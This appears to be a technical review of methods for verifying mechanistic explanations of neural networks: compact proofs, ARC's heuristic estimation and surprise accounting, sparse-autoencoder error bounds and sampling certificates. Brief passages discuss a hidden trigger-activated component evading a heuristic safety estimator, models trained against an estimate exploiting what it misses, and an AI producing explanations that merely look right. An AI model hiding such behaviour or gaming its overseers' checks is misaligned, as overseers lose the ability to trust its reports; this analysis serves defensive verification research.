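Max-of-K has no MLP, so its proofs don't show how to handle a layer of ReLU neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. Its attention is constant, so an MLP with 512 neurons does almost all the computation.

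Earlier researchers had found that the model represents the inputs a and b as waves with a few frequencies k. The MLP receives waves that depend on k(a + b)/2 and outputs waves that depend on k(a + b). Researchers had confirmed this by running the MLP on every input, without explaining how the neurons do it. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons for each frequency approximate the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

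taken over a full circle of angles φ. The right-hand side is largest when the candidate answer c equals a + b. Each neuron has its own angle φ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, with the width set by its weights and the height by its activation.

This makes a short proof possible. The slope of the part of the curve that needs a bound is never above 2, so a rectangle of width w centred on its neuron's angle has an error of at most w²/2. This bound is the same for all a, b and c, so adding the bounds for all the rectangles covers every input at once, with work proportional to the number of neurons. A second term accounts for neurons whose output angle isn't exactly twice their input angle.

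For the four frequencies of the main model, the proved error bounds were between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral, while the true errors were between 3% and 5%. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of the approximation. Errors partly cancel where the rectangles cover too much of the curve in one place and too little next to it, but the researchers don't know how to prove by how much without a lot of computation. The bounds apply to the MLP's output, not the model's accuracy.

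A naive bound that didn't use the explanation was already 85%, so a bound below 100% also doesn't show by itself that the explanation helped. In another 100 models whose neurons had matching input and output frequencies, the integral was a close fit for 82% of the frequencies. The median bound for those frequencies was 40%, about half the naive bound.

The same analysis explained why the logits hardly weaken on inputs where cos(k(a − b)/2) is near zero, even though the known mechanism gives weak answers there. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which strengthens the right answer on those inputs.

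### Failed proofs and faulty explanations

Proofs can also help choose between explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to take two rearrangements of five objects, each one of 120 possibilities, and output the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier papers had explained such networks differently, one using matrices that represent the rearrangements and the other using subsets on which the neurons stay constant. Wu and colleagues combined these ideas into a third, more detailed explanation.

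Their program uses an explanation in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network g that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find how far g's right answer leads its best wrong answer.
3. Bound how much the logits of the real network f can differ from those of g.
4. Count the inputs where the lead is larger than the difference.

This is the inequality ‖f − g‖ ≤ δ from the start of the report, with a separate δ for each input. The program must stay sound even if the explanation is false, so a wrong explanation can only weaken the bound. With the new explanation, symmetry makes g's lead the same for all 14,400 inputs, so one run of g is enough for step 2.

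The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but for about half it proved nothing. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks in this second group didn't follow the explanation. In some, a vector varied between neurons in a group when it should have been the same for all of them, and others lacked some of the required neurons. Among the 55% of networks without these defects, the average accuracy bound was 91.7%.

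The explanation based on constant subsets gave a bound of 0% for every network. Earlier intervention experiments had supported it, but Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated them on a network where that explanation can't be true. A proof was the more demanding test here, but a bound of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because whoever translates it into a program may use unnecessarily pessimistic steps. Wu and colleagues accept that the older explanation contains correct observations.

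### The case against proofs at scale

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K work, concluded from it that proofs are the wrong long-term goal for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between parts of a network, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. This usually means proving that some structure is absent, which is hard even in pure mathematics. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although mathematicians expect it.

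ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead. These treat quantities as unrelated unless someone points out a connection, and they produce a best estimate rather than a bound. The estimate is defeasible, meaning that it may change when someone finds more structure. For example, in an image network, one neuron that detects curves may feed another. A proof about the second neuron would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal, while a heuristic explanation assumes that none does until someone finds one.

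For Max-of-K, ARC produced a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. The resulting accuracy estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are. According to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), such arguments, like formal verification, don't depend on human understanding. They could therefore apply to networks that have no short explanation a person could follow.

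A heuristic estimate, however, comes without a guarantee. It can be too high or too low, with no proven limit on the error. If someone has hidden a component in the network that activates only on a rare trigger, an estimator that hasn't found it may indicate that the network is safe. A sound program's bound would still be true in that situation, though it might be too loose to be useful.

### Surprise accounting

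Without a proof, ARC needs another way to judge explanations. Surprise accounting measures how unlikely the observed behaviour would be by chance, in bits, and counts the explanation's own cost in the same unit:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first part plays the role of proof length and the second that of tightness. An explanation is better if the total is lower.

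ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

Someone then notices that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Recording this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. Each output now has log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise. The outputs together have 106.25 bits, so the total is 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.

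The circuit also has two halves that feed the last gate, and the NOT gates in one half follow a pattern relative to those in the other. Checking the pattern takes 15 bits and makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the estimated chance of TRUE to about 78%. The total hardly changes, at 107.17 bits. Finally, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other. Checking this takes 7 more bits and shows that one half is exactly the negation of the other, so the output must be TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total falls to 23 bits.

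Only the last explanation is a proof. The earlier ones reduce the surprise by more than half but do not rule out the circuit outputting FALSE on some input. ARC expects that for many networks the best available explanation will also fall short of a proof. Under this method, the search can stop when the total surprise matches the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, because there is then no reason to expect a better explanation.

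The number of bits depends on judgements about what to expect by chance, such as treating the choice between AND and OR as a coin toss. That is natural for logic gates, but for a trained network someone has to decide how surprising each regularity in the weights is, and different choices would give different totals.

### Competing with random sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the more concrete goal ARC adopted that year, which is to outperform random sampling. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. In its matching sampling principle, ARC conjectures that some method of reasoning from the weights can be at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. Such a method could be especially useful for rare events, like the activation of the earlier toy neuron, which a small sample can easily miss.

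ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how hard this is even for tiny trained networks. It is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For sequences of two numbers, a model with 10 parameters gives the wrong answer for about one in 13,000 inputs. ARC divided the model's inputs into six regions where the output is linear, and derived the error rate from the slopes.

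The explanation takes about 40 bits. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights accounts for 14, and comparing slopes in four regions accounts for another 4. The other 22 come from the last two regions, where two slopes agree to within one part in 2,048. ARC finds it plausible that training had to do about this much optimisation, and considers the model fully understood.

A model with 32 parameters is more or less understood by the same standard, but one with 432 is not. ARC worked out what five of the larger model's 16 hidden neurons compute. Most of these compute the largest number seen so far, sometimes leaving out one position. But the descriptions are approximate, with larger errors for the more complex neurons, and ARC couldn't use them to adequately estimate the model's 95.3% accuracy. Compounding error is therefore a problem for heuristic explanations too, although they don't have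 to assume the worst case.

Results are better for networks without learned structure. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presented a method for estimating the average output of a randomly initialised MLP without running it. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of individual inputs. For wide networks, its estimates are more accurate than those from sampling, both in theory and in practice. Assuming a lack of structure is most clearly justified when the weights are random. The paper says that practical use requires handling trained networks, which still has to be done, though *Competing with sampling* mentions some progress on trained two-layer MLPs.

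The long-term plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train it until that estimate is acceptably small. ARC notes that this needs an estimator that is robust to adversarial pressure. Training against an estimate rewards a model for any behaviour the estimator misses, so the lack of a guarantee matters most in this use.

### Gross's case for proofs

Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to obtain proofs and turned into a way of measuring understanding. The measure is useful even if nobody ever proves anything about a large model. For example, it already indicates that nonlinear functions are the hardest parts of a network to compress and deserve the most attention. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) similarly treats compact proofs as a general test of explanations, because they directly reward accuracy and simplicity.

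The argument is stronger when AI systems produce the explanations. OpenAI used a language model to label another's neurons, and Gross points out that it is hard to say how far to trust those labels. If an AI system is rewarded for convincing explanations, it may learn to produce ones that merely look right. A short proof with a strong conclusion is much harder to fake, because a simple program can check it.

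But this depends on proving the right statement. An average accuracy of 95% leaves 5% of inputs uncertified, and the dangerous failures may be among them. Gross replied that the proofs already divide the inputs into cases and bound the worst outcome in each, so it is easy to give rare cases more weight or to require that no input fails. Either change might make the bounds much worse.

Gross reported in March 2025 that no fundamental obstacle to scaling had appeared. The main difficulty is noise, which Gross addresses by changing the network instead of relaxing the standard of proof. One project was fine-tuning networks to suppress activity that has no function. This doesn't help with signals that are noise for one task but necessary for another. Those signals might need a more systematic arrangement, such as feature directions chosen so that a simple rule limits their overlap, without the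 need to compare every pair.

The two positions overlap. Gross and colleagues propose typical-case heuristic guarantees as a possible answer to compounding noise, and ARC values the proofs as evidence that shorter arguments contain more insight.

Gross was also working on proofs based on crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of all layers together. Such a proof would contain the features the crosscoder assigns to every input and the accuracy they imply. It would also have to bound how far the real model can depart from this description. Doing that separately for each input would take as much work as running the model, so the proof would need to handle the features one at a time and bound how strongly they interact.

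## Can a feature-level account carry an error bound?

A proof based on features, like the one Gross was planning for crosscoders, has to account for whatever the features leave out. A sparse autoencoder writes an activation h as

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c + e.

Each d is a feature's direction, each z is the strength of that feature on the current input (usually zero), c is a constant vector, and e is the reconstruction error. For a transcoder, the error is the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's output.

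Researchers who trace a computation through features usually draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens, and its edges show how much each node contributes directly to each later one. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) builds such graphs. The graphs also contain error nodes, which hold e for each layer and token position. These constants make a corrected replacement model exact on a single prompt, and nobody tries to interpret them.

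An error node frozen at its value on prompt x₀ makes the explanation exact on x₀, but leaves an error of e(x) − e(x₀) on another prompt x. If e(x) and e(x₀) each have length at most 3, their difference can have length up to 6. Freezing the node can therefore double the worst-case error on other prompts.

Much of the computation passes through error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model with 10 million features for an 18-layer transformer. Shi and colleagues report that 39% of the influence on the output, weighted by strength, ran through at least one error node in this model. The share was 63% with a separate transcoder for each layer and the same total number of features. Shi and colleagues also describe feature circuits for subject–verb agreement in a small language model, where removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

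### Features pruned from the graph

A full graph has too many nodes to read, so people prune it. Pruning discards features that the dictionary did find, so this loss is different from the reconstruction error. In Hanna and colleagues' example, the library keeps the nodes that carry 80% of the influence and the edges that carry 95%.

Those percentages don't limit the change in the output, because influence counts the size of each contribution and ignores its sign. Suppose a feature receives contributions of 4, −3 and 1, which add up to 2. Dropping the smallest keeps 7/8 of the influence but halves the sum. If the feature becomes active only above 1.5, it also switches off and contributes nothing to later nodes.

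Once someone chooses replacement values for the pruned features, a pruned graph becomes a simplified network g whose output can be compared with the original's. It is then a circuit like those that Hadad and colleagues certify, except that it may have been selected from millions of features instead of 72 filters.

### What a worst-case bound would need

For a dictionary at a single layer, the composition rule gives

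‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ L × (largest ‖e‖ on the domain),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the rest of the network. Take an activation of norm 10, an error of norm at most 3 and L = 5. The bound on the output change is 15. A change of that size in the list of logits can move the gap between two logits by about 21, so the bound protects the top token only where it leads by more than 21. To protect a lead of 2, the error would have to stay below 0.28, or 2.8% of the activation.

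Current replacement layers have much larger errors, even on average. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs and attention layers of a 15-layer chess network with sparse modules. For every module, the average error was less than 0.3 times the average size of the output, and the module explained more than 60% of the variance. The unexplained share of the variance can be larger than the relative error because variance excludes the mean. For example, if an activation of size 10 has a fixed part of size 9 and a varying part of size 4.4, an error of 2.7 is 27% of the activation's size but leaves 38% of the variance unexplained.

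For transcoders in an image generator, *DifFRACT* (2026) reports normalised squared errors of 0.04 to 0.23 in the part that processes the image and 0.001 to 0.029 in the part that processes the text. Taking square roots gives relative errors of 0.2 to 0.48 for the image part and 0.03 to 0.17 for the text part.

These figures are all averages over samples, but an error bound requires the largest error on the domain. Finding that error would require running a verifier on the dictionary together with the layers that feed it. Each chess module has 16,384 features, already more than the roughly 10,000 neurons of the largest pruned classifier in the verification work above.

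Error falls slowly as dictionaries grow. Shi and colleagues quote a curve that other researchers fitted to the unexplained variance for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a language model. According to the curve, going from 16,000 features to a million lowers the unexplained share from 31% to 22%, and no number of features brings it below 18.6%. This floor is an extrapolation and may not hold for other methods. Larger dictionaries also tend to have their biggest errors in the same contexts as smaller ones, so adding features may do little to lower the maximum error.

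Replacing several layers at once causes another problem, because many replacement layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. The composition rule needs these constants because researchers usually measure errors on the original network's activations. In one popular design, a feature with a threshold of 0.5 outputs 0 for an input of 0.499 but 0.501 for an input of 0.501. In designs that keep only the k strongest features, the output also jumps when one feature replaces another in the top k.

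### Why the size of the error is a poor guide

A Lipschitz constant of 5 measures only how much the rest of the network amplifies errors in its most sensitive direction. Suppose that, in a space of 1,000 dimensions, the later layers multiply errors in one direction by 5 and errors in all other directions by 0.1. An error of size 3 in a random direction typically changes the output by about 0.56, far below the bound of 15. An error of size 0.5 in the sensitive direction changes it by 2.5, more than four times as much.

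Trained networks show similar gaps. Shi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that devoted 593 features to the region around one high-variance direction. Overwriting that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the output, except at the first token. An autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output used two features for the same region. In another experiment they review, a component with only 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance carried most of the vector's effect. Replacing that component with the one from another concept's vector put the other concept among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest of the vector was replaced instead.

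Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that methods can rank in opposite orders on the two measures. They kept only the most active neurons of each MLP, typically 32 to 128 per token, and compared the result with transcoders. On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons at first did badly on both reconstruction error and the KL divergence between the models' outputs. They then trained a linear map to correct the pruned MLP's output. This brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but the reconstruction error remained substantially higher. Adding further terms to the correction reduced the reconstruction error without improving the KL divergence.

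The comparison somewhat favored the linear map, because its training directly rewarded low KL divergence, while transcoders normally train on reconstruction alone. But the result still shows that choosing between the two methods by reconstruction error would mean picking the one whose outputs are further from the original's.

An error's size gives some information about its effect on the model. In tests that Shi and colleagues cite, parts of an autoencoder's error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their length. It is therefore reasonable to compare errors of the same origin by size, but much riskier to compare errors from different methods or layers this way.

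### Attributions without a bound

The appeal of transcoders is that they make edges easy to compute. If feature i has strength z and direction d, and a later feature reads along the direction u, then the direct contribution of the first to the second is

z × (d · u).

Only z depends on the input. Shi and colleagues point out that d · u is a property of the transcoder and describes the model only to the extent that the transcoder does. No bound on the approximation error carries over to the attributions.

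Leaving normalisation aside, if the error (the part an explanation leaves out) has length at most 3, it changes the input to a later feature by at most 3 when that feature's reading direction has length 1. If the input without the error is more than 3 above the feature's threshold, the feature is active whatever the error is. If that input is within 3 of the threshold, the error may determine whether the feature is active.

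Even a small output error wouldn't guarantee accurate edges, because edges depend on slopes. The function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the derivatives of transcoders with those of the MLPs they imitate. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the derivatives agree up to scale. Nearly all the agreement came from features that closely match a single neuron of the MLP.

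The features can also be wrong. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a language model on children's stories with MLPs that use only 8 of their 8,192 neurons at a time, so the correct sparse description is known. A transcoder with the same width and sparsity had a normalised squared error of 0.01, but the cosine similarity between each true output direction and the closest learned one averaged only 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. For a sparse autoencoder, the squared error was 0.038 and the average similarity 0.465.

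In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) derive a guarantee about the whole model from the effect of a reconstruction error. The guarantee is based on random samples and covers the model's average loss, not its attributions.

### Guarantees from random samples

Sampling can't bound the largest error, but it can bound how often a large error occurs. Call an input a failure if the explanation's output differs from the model's by more than a chosen tolerance. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 independent inputs would be

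0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497.

Someone who tests 3,000 inputs and finds no failures can state, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the limit on the failure rate, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million samples. The test needs no Lipschitz constant because it runs the network and the explanation and compares their outputs directly. It works for a network of any size and for any explanation that can run as a model.

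A researcher has to choose the explanation before the test. If they try 100 explanations on the same inputs and report one that never failed, that one may have passed by luck. To keep the overall risk at 5%, they can allow each explanation a risk of 0.05%, which raises the number of inputs needed to about 7,600. The number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so choosing among even a huge number of explanations can be feasible.

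Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar guarantee for averages. If a quantity always lies in a range of width Δ, then with 95% confidence its true average exceeds the average over N samples by at most Δ × √(1.5/N). For a range of width 17 and N = 10,000, this margin is about 0.21.

### Sparse Semantic Dimension

Both ideas appear in a certificate that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal published in February 2026 in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*. They wanted to explain why language models predict new text well even though the models have enough parameters to memorise a great deal. Classical bounds that count parameters are vacuous for such models, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count features instead.

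They insert a pretrained sparse autoencoder at one layer and keep the 64 strongest features on each input. They run the model on 6,250 calibration sequences of 32 tokens and collect every feature that appears, which gives a pool of P features out of a dictionary of m. A proxy model then uses only features from the pool. With high probability,

model's average loss ≤ proxy's loss + loss gap + ηB + B√(SSD/2N) + a small margin.

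The loss is the number of bits of surprise per token. The loss gap is the average difference between the losses of the model with and without the autoencoder, η is the share of inputs that need a feature outside the pool, and N is the number of test sequences. B is the largest possible loss. To make it finite, the method mixes every prediction half and half with uniform guessing. The Sparse Semantic Dimension is

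SSD = P × (1 + ln(m/P)),

an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of possible pools of size P.

The assumptions are that the model and the autoencoder are fixed in advance, that the test sequences are independent draws from one distribution, and that the pool covers all but a share η of inputs. The February calculation uses the measured η without a correction for sampling error, which would add less than 0.1 bits. These are the results for N = 70,000, in bits, for ordinary English and for random tokens:

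| Model and text | Proxy loss | Loss gap | ηB | SSD term | Bound | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, English | 7.35 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 6.96 | 14.86 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, random | 16.19 | 0.06 | 1.93 | 6.95 | 25.23 | 15.62 |
| Gemma 2B, English | 6.39 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 6.49 | 13.60 | 17.97 |
| Gemma 2B, random | 18.78 | 0.14 | 1.67 | 6.48 | 27.17 | 17.97 |

Both bounds for English are better than guessing, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call them non-vacuous. But the SSD term makes up almost half of each, and most of that term is there because the formula overestimates the logarithm of the number of possible pools. GPT-2's pool contains all but 186 of 24,576 features. The logarithm of the number of ways to choose those 186 is about 1,090, but the SSD is 24,575. With the exact count, the term would drop from 6.96 bits to about 1.5. A pool with 99% of the dictionary is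 also weak evidence that the model uses a small vocabulary of features, even though each input activates few of them.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use the exact count in the later paper, published in June. They concede that the term isn't needed if the pool comes from separate calibration data, because the pool is then fixed before the test. For GPT-2 small with 2,000 test sequences, the bound is 14.0 bits with the term and 9.2 bits without it. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the model, without an autoencoder, gives 7.6 bits.

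The exact count also reversed one of the February findings. In February, Gemma 2B needed about 28,000 test sequences for a non-vacuous bound and GPT-2 small needed about 55,000, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal took as a sign that larger models learn more compressible features. In June, GPT-2 needed 2,000 and Gemma needed 3,008. The two models have different vocabularies and dictionaries, so neither order is much evidence about the effect of model size.

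### What the average-loss certificate tells us about an explanation

A direct test bounds the model's loss more tightly, so bounding it through the autoencoder is useful only for what this reveals about the autoencoder. The most informative part is the loss gap, which measured 0.915 bits over 10,000 sequences for layer 30 of Llama 3 8B. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average gap is then at most about 1.12 bits with 95% confidence, which gives the feature dictionary a statistical certificate.

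The results depend strongly on the layer. The last column shows how low the bound could go with unlimited test data, compared with 16.97 bits for guessing.

| Llama 3 8B, layer | Loss gap (bits) | Same top token as the model | Lowest possible bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 0.8% | 26.3 |
| 12 | 6.84 | 14.7% | 19.3 |
| 20 | 3.45 | 36.2% | 12.5 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 67.0% | 7.2 |

To find out why early layers do so badly, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared activations a few layers later, with and without the autoencoder. For early layers the discrepancy was noticeable from the start and grew quickly, while for late layers it started small and hardly grew. GPT-2 small showed much less difference between layers. Part of the problem may come from the test, which keeps the 64 strongest features even if a dictionary was trained with another rule.

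Being better than guessing is a very low standard for an explanation. The layer 20 dictionary meets it with enough data, although inserting that dictionary changes the model's top token almost two thirds of the time. The guarantee also covers only the average. A dictionary that lost 9 bits on one sequence in ten and nothing on the others would have a gap of 0.9 bits, about the same as layer 30.

Covering rare features takes many calibration tokens. With 0.28 million tokens, 25% of Llama's test inputs needed a feature outside the pool. That share fell to 0.3% with 2.24 million tokens, and the bound for layer 30 fell from 12.1 to 7.9 bits.

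### Changed inputs and adversaries

All of these guarantees hold for the distribution that supplied the samples. If a new distribution makes no input more than w times as likely as before, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of w. A limit of 0.1% becomes 1% when w = 10 and 100% when w = 1,000, at which point it guarantees nothing. Inputs in deployment can easily exceed that ratio. A certificate based on 32-token pieces of web text doesn't cover long conversations, because the samples don't include any.

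The random tokens in the table show this failure. The English certificate for Gemma bounds the average loss at 13.60 bits, and the loss on random tokens is above 18 bits. The bound of 27.17 bits for random tokens is correct, but obtaining it required repeating every measurement on them. Someone with only the English certificate would have had no warning that the loss could be this high.

The loss gap can improve when the inputs become stranger. On random tokens, it shrank from 0.50 to 0.14 bits for Gemma because the model was close to guessing with or without the autoencoder. The share of inputs with an unfamiliar feature is a better signal, but dividing the ηB term by B shows that it reached only about 9% on random inputs. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal instead recommend watching the number of active features per input, which rose sharply on noise and may be a useful alarm, but also has no guarantee.

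An attacker can choose inputs instead of sampling them from the test distribution. An explanation that fails on 0.05% of ordinary inputs has a 22% chance of showing no failures in a test of 3,000 inputs. An attacker who can run both the network and the explanation needs about 2,000 random attempts to find a failing input, or fewer with a guided search, and can then reuse it.
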